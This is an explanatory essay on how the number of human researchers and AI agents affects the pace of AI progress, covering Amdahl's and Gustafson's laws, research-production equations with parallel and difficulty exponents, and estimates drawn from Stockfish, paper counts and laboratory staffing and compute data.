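# How the number of researchers affects the speed of AI progress

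## What it means for more researchers to speed up AI progress

Artificial intelligence advances through research, in which people think of changes to how an AI system learns, test them on computers and keep the ones that work. Companies and universities can put more people on this work, and companies now also use AI agents, which are AI systems that write code or run experiments with little supervision. How much this speeds up progress is partly a question for economists, who study how research turns into new technology. Computer designers have argued since the 1960s about a closely related question, which is how much faster a calculation runs on many processors than on one.

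Suppose a laboratory expects to need twelve months to reach the next level of capability, but doubles its research staff on the first day and changes nothing else. It would get there in six months only if each new researcher added as much as each existing one, and nobody waited for a colleague's result or duplicated it. Most of the debate is about how much longer than six months it would take.

### Output, progress and lead

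"Speeding up AI" can mean that researchers produce more, that the best systems improve faster, or that one laboratory pulls further ahead of its rivals. People often cite evidence for one of these as if it were evidence for another.

Output is the easiest thing to count. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a figure from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its engineers merged (accepted into the shared program) roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A longer program is not necessarily better, so this figure is weak evidence of how fast Claude improved. *AI software progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a stricter count. Contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged code that represented very high effort on about 2% of working days in the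 second quarter of 2025 and on about 8% a year later. This is better evidence that people are getting more hard work done, but it still measures output.

Even a real rise in productivity does not speed up progress by the same factor. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or a factor of about 40. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if staff did everything about five times faster. Both estimates are above the factor of 2 that would be enough if progress rose in proportion to productivity.

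Hiring more researchers may not lengthen a laboratory's lead over its rivals, because rivals copy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that if other laboratories can easily replicate an innovation, they catch up shortly after the breakthrough. For example, if the leader hires more people and moves faster, a rival that always copies its work six months later is still six months behind. The gap in quality between their systems grows, because more progress now happens in six months, but the rival has sped up too.

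### How to express the pace

*Research effort* is the total of labour and other inputs that go into research in a given period. At an AI laboratory, the other inputs include the computing power used to test ideas. Doubling the staff therefore does not double research effort unless the other inputs also double.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the computation it takes to train a system to a fixed level of capability, so it triples when the computation required falls to a third. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The time it takes to train a model that matches it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. The name is slightly misleading because most estimates also count the computation saved by better training data.

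*Elasticity* is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If a café takes on 10% more staff and serves 5% more customers, the elasticity is about 0.5. In symbols, for an output Y and an input X,

ε = ∂ log Y / ∂ log X

and if the elasticity is a constant a, then Y is proportional to X^a. Applied to the number of researchers and the pace of progress, that constant is the parallel exponent, λ.

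With an elasticity of 0.5, assumed here only for illustration, doubling the researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and the laboratory with the twelve-month target reaches it in eight and a half months. This holds only if all the progress comes from research. In practice laboratories also train each generation of models on more computing power, and capability depends on the product of that computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training computation grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year and, on the older estimates, that efficiency grows by a factor of about 3. At those rates efficiency contributes a little over 40% of the combined growth (in logarithms). Making efficiency grow 41% faster therefore speeds up overall progress by only about 17%, and the laboratory reaches its target in about ten months.

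### Why the pace is hard to measure

The figure of 3 times a year is uncertain. It comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The Epoch AI essay on software progress gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) analyses models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates 16 to 60 times a year. The rate is hard to measure partly because companies often don't disclose how much computation went into a model. Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model Claude Mythos Preview worked for at least 16 hours on the long tasks set by the evaluation organisation METR, which is near the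 limit of what those tasks can measure.

It is also unclear how much of the measured gain in efficiency is due to researchers. Earlier work estimated that efficiency grew by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations of that period one at a time from small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that innovations they did not test added less than another factor of 10. Much of the gap seems to come from a few inventions whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In one comparison that the Epoch AI essay reproduces, the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run with thirty times the computation, with no new invention in between. If a good part of "algorithmic"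 progress came from buying bigger computers, studies that credit it to growing numbers of researchers overstate how much each researcher contributed.

It is even harder to separate the effects of the inputs when they all grow together. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories multiply by 2 to 3 each year, and the world's stock of AI chips by about 3.3. Research directions also change. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many capability tests began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to models that reason at length before they answer. The index doesn't show how much of that speedup came from extra staff.

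The cleanest remedy would be an experiment in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but concede that it would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make if only their number of researchers doubled, if only their computing power doubled, and if both doubled. The answers would be opinions, but research managers make this trade-off as part of their job.

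### Work that can be shared and work that must wait

Whichever of these estimates is right, adding researchers can't speed up steps that have to happen in order and take a fixed time. Ten cooks can peel a sack of potatoes about ten times as fast as one, but a cake still needs its forty minutes in the oven. Peeling is *parallel work*, which different workers can do at the same time, while baking is *serial work*, which has to follow the mixing and come before the icing. AI laboratories do plenty of both. Their staff can test separate ideas side by side, but a team that wants to learn from a training run has to let it finish, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the largest runs can take three months or more.

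The classic treatment comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the idea that the future lay in machines with many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on managing data, he observed, and this "housekeeping" appeared to be sequential. A specialised machine might halve it but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then cap the gain at five to seven times, whatever happened to the rest of the calculation. His paper contains no equations, but the argument fits into the formula that now bears his name:

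speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of workers. Suppose a project would take one person 100 weeks, and 90 of those weeks are work that can run in parallel, so p = 0.9. Ten workers finish the parallel part in 9 weeks, but the serial part still takes 10 weeks, so the project takes 19 weeks, a speed-up of about 5.3. A hundred workers need 10.9 weeks, a speed-up of about 9.2. The serial part takes 10 weeks however many workers there are, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

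| Parallel share of the work | 10 workers | 100 workers | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

The elasticity in this model shrinks as the team grows. With p = 0.9, going from 10 workers to 20 makes the project 31% faster, while going from 100 to 200 makes it 4% faster. A team could therefore slow down a lot if it lost most of its researchers, yet speed up little if it hired many more. In the example, cutting a team from 100 to 10 reduces its speed by 43%, while expanding it from 100 to 1,000 increases its speed by 8%. This weakens the headcount part of an argument by Chan and colleagues. They suggest that large speed-ups from automated researchers are plausible because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower.

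Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size as workers join. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, thought this almost never true in practice. He worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, where his group had a machine with 1,024 processors and three physics programs with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8%. For a task of fixed size the formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. The group reported 1,016 to 1,021. The trick, if it is one, is that they had enlarged the problems to suit the machine. Scientists with a faster computer usually run a finer simulation in the same time rather than the old simulation in less time, and the serial parts, such as loading the program, hardly grow. If s′ is the share of time that the parallel machine spends on serial work, then

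scaled speed-up = n + (1 − n)s′

With s′ = 0.1, ten workers do 9.1 times as much work as one in the same period, and a hundred do 90.1 times as much. This multiple keeps growing without limit as more workers are added.

Both formulas are correct, and which one suits AI research depends on what the extra people do. Amdahl's applies if the goal is a particular system and each experiment on the way to it depends on the last, in which case the staff soon run out of ways to help. But research has no fixed list of tasks. A laboratory with ten times the staff can try a hundred ideas between big training runs instead of ten. It will probably find a better one, and it may then need fewer of these runs to reach its goal. Gustafson's formula counts all hundred ideas as useful work, though, and the ninetieth idea on a laboratory's list is presumably worse than the ninth. His physicists did not have this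 problem because they wanted the larger simulations they ran.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same two arguments to people who work with AI agents. In his model, the serial part is the human judgement needed when a decision is too new for the agent to guess what the person wants. If 30% of the decisions in a task are like this, the formula caps the speed-up at about 3.3 times, however many agents work on it. Agents can still take on many more routine tasks in the same time, which is Gustafson's point. Liang's simulations only work out the consequences of his own assumptions, so they are not evidence about real laboratories. He says the assumption most likely to fail is that agents do not learn during a task. An agent that did learn would need less and less human judgement as the work went on.

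### Bigger laboratories, and agents on top

The question has become practical because the AI workforce is changing quickly. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 employees during the year. These totals include sales and product staff, so they overstate the number of researchers.

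The number of AI agents doing research is growing faster than the number of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents and similar use had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They divide the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that OpenAI can generate in a day, on the order of 10 trillion, by the roughly 500,000 that correspond to a researcher's working day.

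Current systems do not meet the condition in that estimate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a trial of six leading models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If later models do, even the low figure of 2 million would be nearly 400 times Anthropic's staff, though a much smaller multiple of the number of AI researchers worldwide. Using estimates from laboratories that doubled or tripled in a year would then mean extrapolating far beyond the growth those laboratories experienced.

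## Diminishing returns to researchers working at the same time

Forecasters need a formula that relates the pace of progress to the number of researchers, so that they can extrapolate from a laboratory that doubles its staff to one with hundreds of times as many workers. Most use one that goes back to *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), which is about whole economies. Earlier models implied that a bigger research workforce makes an economy grow faster permanently, but Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this. Later figures support his argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

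In its usual form the equation is

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time, and L is the number of researchers at work at that moment. The parallel exponent λ determines how much faster A rises when there are more researchers, and the difficulty exponent β determines how much harder progress becomes as A rises. (The full version has a constant in front, which only sets the units.)

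Progress in AI usually comes as a multiple per year rather than an absolute amount, so it helps to divide both sides by A:

(dA/dt) / A = L^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is now the growth rate of A, or the pace of progress. If β were 0, the same team would improve the technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already was. If β were 1, the team would add the same absolute amount every year, which would be a shrinking percentage. β could be negative if each advance made the next one easier, for example by giving researchers better tools.

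Because λ is constant, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^λ, whether the laboratory goes from 10 researchers to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, the gain from each doubling shrinks towards zero. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models therefore put no limit on how much research people can usefully do in parallel, though there may well be one.

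| Parallel exponent λ | Pace with 10 times the researchers | Researchers needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.6× | 2.5× |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 4× |
| 0.4 | 2.5× | 5.7× |
| 0.2 | 1.6× | 32× |

To double its pace, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would have to hire about 1,500 more people if the top row is right, and 31,000 more if the bottom row is right.

### Why λ should be below 1

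The simplest reason for diminishing returns is duplication. If two teams each discover the same way to train a model with half the computation, the field gains only one discovery. As Epoch AI puts it, two copies of the same paper or blueprint are worth no more than one. Economists call ideas "non-rival", meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. This is also why research is so valuable, since everyone can run a better algorithm on the computers they already own, but it means that a field needs to find each idea only once.

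Suppose a field has 100 equally good ideas to try, and each team picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. Ten teams will try 9.6 different ideas on average, so they waste very little work. A hundred teams will try about 63, and a thousand teams will try nearly all 100. The first tenfold increase in teams multiplies the number of ideas tried by 6.6, and the second by only 1.6. In the equation, λ is about 0.8 for the first increase and 0.2 for the second.

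Real researchers don't choose their projects at random. A manager can assign ideas so that no two people work on the same one, although keeping track of who is doing what takes time. Rival companies have no shared manager, and they sometimes knowingly duplicate each other's work because each hopes to be the first to patent the result or turn it into a product.

Economists call the overall effect "stepping on toes", and duplicated work explains only part of it. For example, average ability may fall as a field grows, because the most able people tend to go into research first. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that this accounts for around half of what looks like stepping on toes.

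Adding copies of an AI model doesn't lower the average ability of the researchers, because the millionth copy is exactly as able as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that λ would be closer to 1 for AI researchers than for human ones. If λ rose from 0.75 to 0.875, ten times as many researchers would make progress 7.5 times as fast, instead of 5.6 times. But copies of one model have the same training and may well come up with the same ideas, so a thousand of them could duplicate one another's work more than a thousand people would. It is unclear which effect is larger.

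### Crowding now and harder ideas later

A field where ideas are getting harder to find looks a lot like a crowded one, because in both cases progress doesn't keep up with the growing number of researchers. Economists call the growing difficulty "fishing out", since researchers find the easy ideas first and the ones that remain take more effort. In the equation, β represents fishing out and is separate from λ.

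Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, and a laboratory quadruples its staff overnight. Its pace doubles at once, then falls by 16% with every doubling of efficiency. By the time efficiency has risen sixteenfold, the laboratory is back at its original pace with four times the staff. The extra people are still useful, because the pace would halve the same day if they left. Their departure would remove the extra crowding, which depends on how many people are working now, but not the added difficulty, which depends on what people have already discovered.

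The same number of working years can also produce different amounts of progress, depending on how many researchers work at once. With λ = 0.5, ten researchers make as much progress in one year as one researcher makes in 3.2 years. If ideas did not get harder to find, one researcher working for ten years would get about three times as far as the ten researchers get in one year. Both cases use ten years of labour, so a measure of total research effort would not show the difference.

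It is difficult to measure λ and β separately, because steady growth reveals only the ratio between them. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate g_L, the pace of progress settles at the level where the extra researchers just make up for the extra difficulty:

g_A = (λ/β) · g_L

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology, and λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. For the economy as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so technology improves by 1.25% a year. They take β from Bloom and colleagues, who estimated it as 3.1 assuming λ = 1, and as 2.4 assuming λ = 0.75. Values of λ = 0.2 and β = 0.64 would fit the 4% and 1.25% growth rates just as well, because λ/β would be the same.

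These pairs of values fit the past equally well, but they imply different results if the number of researchers rose tenfold overnight. The pace of progress would rise tenfold at λ = 1 and by only 60% at λ = 0.2. Economists could explain a century of steady growth without knowing which pair was right. But forecasting the effects of a sudden, large increase in AI agents requires knowing λ, because that increase would be much more like the overnight one.

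MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how much research effort would have to grow for the world to make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, and both exponents affect the answer. With λ = 0.75, raising the pace tenfold on the first day takes 21.5 times as many researchers. Ideas then get harder to find ten times faster than usual, so the number of researchers has to keep growing by 40% a year to hold the new pace, which is about a 29-fold increase over the decade. Multiplying the two increases gives a total increase of about 620-fold.

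If λ were 0.4 and the ratio λ/β stayed the same, the 40% would not change, but the initial jump would have to be 316-fold and the total would be about 9,000. The paper's conclusion that such a decade is likely would probably still hold, because even in its conservative scenario, research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI systems match human researchers.

### The values forecasters assume

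There is little evidence for the assumed values. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 because Bloom and colleagues did, and they add that a paper by Jones and Williams gives some evidence for a value above 0.5. They consider 0.75 conservative. It implies that a hundred times the research effort over a year has about the same effect as making research 30 times faster. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) set out to combine published estimates from the wider economics literature, and noted that the results varied so much that the size of the effect was difficult to assess.

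*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, sets λ at about 0.4 for human labour. This value is based on an estimate for one piece of software, the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data available. Epoch AI describes the estimate as only a weak anchor. The model also uses the same value for research on computer chips, which is very different from improving a chess program.

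The exponent in the *GATE* equations is much lower, at 0.14, because the input is money rather than people. Epoch AI assumes that 10% more spending yields about 3.5% more research labour, so the exponent for researchers, 0.4, is multiplied by 0.35. One likely reason labour grows more slowly than spending is that laboratories competing for the same few experts drive up salaries. With an exponent of 0.14, ten times the budget raises the pace by only 38%. Treating 0.14 as the exponent for researchers would greatly understate how useful Epoch AI thinks extra researchers are.

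It is also doubtful whether the 0.14 figure would apply to AI agents. A laboratory does not have to outbid its rivals for each new copy of an agent, although the computing power agents need can get expensive when demand is high. The range that Epoch AI considers for money is very wide, from 0.0625 to 1. Ten times the budget would raise the pace by 15% at the bottom of that range and tenfold at the top.

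Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use λ = 0.6 and say that they know of no good evidence about the value. Their paper, for the research organisation Forethought, is about how fast AI would improve once AI systems did all the research on it. The 0.6 is not directly comparable with the other figures because they apply it to labour and experiment compute together. They first combine the two inputs:

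R = L^α · C^(1−α)

R is the combined research input, L is labour, C is experiment compute, and α is the relative importance of labour, which they put at 0.5. They then raise R to the power λ, so the exponent on the number of researchers is λ × α, or 0.3. If only the number of researchers goes up, ten times as many would double the pace of progress. They treat exponents from 0.15 to 0.6 as plausible, so ten times the researchers could multiply the pace by between 1.4 and 4.

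The central values for researchers alone are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.75. The highest comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose basic formula makes technological progress depend only on thinking. They acknowledge that the need for experiments, equipment and physical labour would slow progress, and that the real speed-up would be smaller than the formula implies.

Both models with lower values derive β from λ, so an error in λ carries over to β. In *GATE*, r for software is 1.25, which together with λ = 0.4 gives β = 0.32. If λ were actually 0.75, the same method would give β = 0.6. Davidson and Houlden also start with an estimate of r, because they think the evidence about r is better than the evidence about either exponent.

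This is one reason why Davidson and Houlden can treat the exponent on labour as less important than their other assumptions. They study a feedback loop in which better AI software provides more research labour, which then improves the software. In their model, this loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, and the exponent on labour only affects how quickly that happens. However, the exponent alone determines how much a laboratory would gain next month from having ten times the staff.

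### A thousand researchers or one fast one

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has suggested checking low values of λ against common sense. Making a researcher do everything k times as fast multiplies the pace of progress by k. According to the equation, a team of n researchers therefore makes progress as fast as one researcher working n^λ times as fast. With λ = 0.4, a thousand researchers match one who works 16 times as fast. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers and engineers of average skill, they would make no more progress in a year than one of them could make alone in 16 years, if ideas did not get harder to find in the meantime. With λ = 0.2, that one researcher would need only four years.

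An exponent of 0.4 makes a thousand researchers equivalent to one who works 16 times as fast. Greenblatt finds this really implausible, and the implication of 0.2 even more so. He allows a very slight chance that OpenAI's best researcher, working at 16 times normal speed, could compete with the whole company. But the equation compares people of the same average skill, so this doesn't make 0.4 plausible. The 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use is more plausible by this test, since it makes a thousand researchers equivalent to one who works 178 times as fast.

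The test assumes that λ is the same from one researcher to a thousand, but it may not be. A value of 0.4 could be right for a laboratory that already has plenty of researchers and adds more. It implies that 1,000 researchers are worth 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which sounds reasonable. If λ were 0.8 up to 100 researchers and 0.4 from there on, 1,000 researchers would be worth one working 100 times as fast. In the discussion that followed Greenblatt's objection, one guess at λ for the increases that laboratories are likely to see was a median of about 0.55, with 0.4 still quite plausible.

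Part of the disagreement may be about what λ includes. Greenblatt's test measures how much less useful many workers are than one fast worker. But a low λ may also reflect extra workers having to share the same computers, which would hold back a fast worker too. Davidson and Houlden separate these two effects in one of their calculations. They apply the exponent of 0.6 only to the number of researchers, and then the exponent of 0.5 to all labour, whether it comes from more people or faster ones. The overall exponent on the number of researchers is still 0.3, but a thousand researchers are now worth one who works 63 times as fast, rather than the 8 times that would result from putting 0.3 directly into Greenblatt's test.

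Greenblatt's objection is therefore strong against a constant λ of 0.2 or 0.4, and much weaker against 0.4 as a value for large laboratories. But people who defend 0.4 by saying that λ falls as teams grow should expect it to keep falling. Forecasts about AI agents depend on the value of λ between a few thousand and several million researchers, where it could be lower than in any laboratory so far.

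## What the data on software and AI research show

Because λ is hard to measure, researchers usually estimate r, the returns to research effort, by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast the research behind it grows. They have done this for several kinds of software and for AI laboratories. Of the cases below, only a chess program had good enough data to give a usable estimate of λ as well.

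### From two growth rates to r

With I for research effort and θ for the constant that the earlier version of the equation left out, the pace of progress is

g_A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log g_A = log θ + λ log I − β log A

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side stays the same over time, and so does log θ. The rise in λ log I must then exactly cancel the rise in β log A. Each year log I rises by g_I, the growth rate of research effort, and log A rises by g_A, so

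λ · g_I = β · g_A

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

These growth rates are logarithmic, so something that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. If research effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. The method needs only two averages, so it is attractive when data are scarce.

But two averages aren't enough to determine λ, either for AI or for the whole economy. An r of 1.2 fits λ = 0.3 with β = 0.25 and λ = 0.9 with β = 0.75 equally well. Ten times the staff would make the pace about twice as fast in the first case and about eight times as fast in the second.

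With either pair of values, a laboratory that permanently has ten times the staff it would otherwise have had ends up, in the long run, with algorithms about 16 times as efficient (10^1.2). Reaching that level takes three times as long if λ is 0.3.

### How little a long record can reveal

Growth is never perfectly steady, and the irregularities could in principle be used to estimate λ and β separately. If research effort jumped one year and progress sped up at once, that would be evidence of a high λ. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calculates that if the logarithms of effort and efficiency have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size for telling λ and β apart is only 1 − ρ² times the actual size. A correlation of 0.9 leaves about a fifth of the data, and a correlation of 0.99 leaves about a fiftieth.

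Erdil and colleagues applied this to the figures for the US economy from which Bloom and colleagues derived a β of 3.1. The number of researchers and the level of technology have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three years would if the two were uncorrelated. The best fit for λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. The usual statistical test couldn't rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference to progress. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks a growing research workforce drove American productivity must have reasons other than these data. The ratio r can be estimated much more precisely. If λ is positive, r is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

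### Stockfish

Stockfish is a frequently updated open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024, derived from its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. They treated a gain of about 99 points as equivalent to a doubling of computing speed. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes to the program. This number was much less closely correlated with efficiency than the number of researchers was with technology in the American data, so they could estimate both exponents.

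The estimated λ is 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and the estimated β is 0.48 (standard error 0.07), so r is about 0.83. At that λ, ten times as many tests would make progress about 2.5 times as fast, with a range of 1.7 to 3.5 times at two standard errors either way.

Dividing the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This shortcut fails because Stockfish was not on a steady growth path. If the fitted exponents are right, 23% more tests a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so progress would have slowed unless testing grew faster. Part of the progress came in a single jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The estimates for AI laboratories also divide growth rates, and nobody has a detailed enough record of AI progress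 to check them against a fitted value.

The Stockfish result is also uncertain. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the record and predicted the rest, including the number of tests improved the prediction only slightly. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, which could make tests look more useful than they are.

The biggest problem with using this estimate to decide how many researchers to hire is that its input is tests rather than people. Tests run on computers, so they are at least as close to experiment compute as to labour. If ten times as many developers shared the same machines, the number of tests might hardly rise, and the estimate doesn't show what the extra people would add. In *GATE*, Epoch AI nevertheless based a λ of 0.4 for human researchers on this estimate. This assumes that people are like tests and that AI research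 is like chess programming.

### Estimates from papers and authors

For other kinds of software, the only figure for progress is often an average over many years. Erdil and colleagues collected such averages for four fields. Two are in AI: computer vision, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The others are SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming, a method for finding the best way to allocate limited resources. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject.

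One average can't determine two exponents, so λ and β were estimated with a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. The starting ranges were deliberately wide, giving each exponent a 90% chance of lying between 0.08 and 12.7.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | r (90% range) | λ (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 1.4 (0.3–6.0) |
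| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | 1.5 (0.3–6.7) |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | 2.1 (0.4–11.3) |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | 1.3 (0.2–5.8) |

The ranges for r are wide but informative, while those for λ are so wide that they are close to useless. In computer vision, ten times as many authors could multiply the pace by anything from two to a million. The central values for λ are all above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, but the ranges are too wide for this to be evidence against crowding.

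In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research effort by the number of papers. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. They too got exponents on research effort above 1, which they call unrealistic. They hope r is still about right even though the data can't be used to estimate λ and β separately.

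Other forecasts already rely on these numbers. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI systems did all AI research, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and there were no other obstacles. Counts of papers are limited evidence for such a strong forecast. Ho and Whitfill cut r to a third for the case where labour grows but computing power does not, which puts all their estimates below 1.

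Paper counts also miss ideas that come from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers. Residual connections owe a lot to work in computer vision, so a count of papers about language leaves out some of the research that improved language models. Adding all the computer vision papers would not fix this, because many of them have nothing to do with language models.

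### Estimates from the laboratories' own inputs

A second estimate by Ho and Whitfill avoids papers and uses OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power multiplied by about 3.7 a year and its staff by about 2.3, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. To combine the two inputs into one measure of effort, they weighted each by its share of research spending. They put the share of computing power at 67%, which leaves about 33% for labour:

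r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85 are the logarithmic growth rates of efficiency, computing power and staff.

Spending shares are useful because a laboratory chooses how to divide its budget. If another million dollars spent on salaries produced more research than another million spent on computing power, the laboratory would move money from computers to salaries until the difference disappeared. At that point, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. Cunningham and colleagues add that even if laboratories don't divide their budgets perfectly, the shares still reflect their beliefs about each input's value.

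The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is simpler. They assume that efficiency triples every year, that staff triple too, and that computing power for experiments grows at about the same rate, since the world's stock of AI chips multiplies by 3.3 a year. When all the inputs triple, research effort triples whatever the spending shares are, so

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

Their calibration leaves out the computing power used to run AI agents for research, which was probably a small input until recently. This input has since grown very quickly, so they think research effort is now growing much faster than the calibration assumes.

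A software feedback loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, so even a small error in r can change the prediction. The errors are probably not small, since estimates of how fast efficiency grows range from 1.5 times a year, which Cunningham and colleagues cite for pre-training of small models, to Epoch AI's best guess of 10 times a year for all training.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if research effort doubles every year | r if research effort triples every year |
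|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The calibration also combines data from different periods, since the efficiency figure covers 2012 to 2023 and the staff figures begin in 2022. Research effort probably grew more slowly before the commercial boom, in which case r for the earlier period was above 1.

Leaving out research by outsiders also lowers the estimate of r. Laboratories use ideas from universities, where both staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including that work would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. Ho and Whitfill raise the possible objection that outsiders' ideas may be much less useful to a laboratory because nobody has shown that they work in very large training runs.

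### How fast laboratory staff have grown

In Epoch AI's data, total staff at frontier laboratories grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2023 and 2025. Whitfill and Wu found the same range for Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues draw on both sources and use the top of the range in their calibration. Growth may have slowed since, at least at OpenAI, whose hiring plan for 2026 would multiply its staff by only 1.8.

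These figures count everyone on the payroll. If a laboratory grows in a year from 400 employees to 1,200, and from 300 researchers to 600, its staff triples but its research workforce only doubles. This pattern is likely when a company starts to sell products. Even an exact count of researchers would include a new graduate and the inventor of a major technique with equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask laboratories for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and show their seniority.

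The growth rate of the research workforce hardly affects the estimate of r. If labour makes up a third of research effort and computing power multiplies by 3.3 a year, r is 0.95 when the number of researchers triples every year and 1.07 when it doubles. The difference is small because labour has a modest weight and computing power has been growing at a similar rate to the workforce. The estimate therefore contains very little information about what researchers contribute.

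### Staff and computing power grew together

Suppose a laboratory's staff, computing power and algorithmic efficiency all triple every year. If β is 0.6, an exponent of 0.5 on researchers and 0.1 on computing power would fit this history perfectly, and so would the reverse. But if the laboratory had ten times as many researchers and the same computing power, its progress would be 3.2 times as fast with the first pair of exponents and only 1.26 times as fast with the second.

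Spending shares can help to choose between the two, assuming laboratories divide their budgets well. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research, so labour made up 41% of the total. Ho and Whitfill get about 25% when they count only research staff and include pay in shares and a broader set of research costs. Computing power is the more important input by either estimate.

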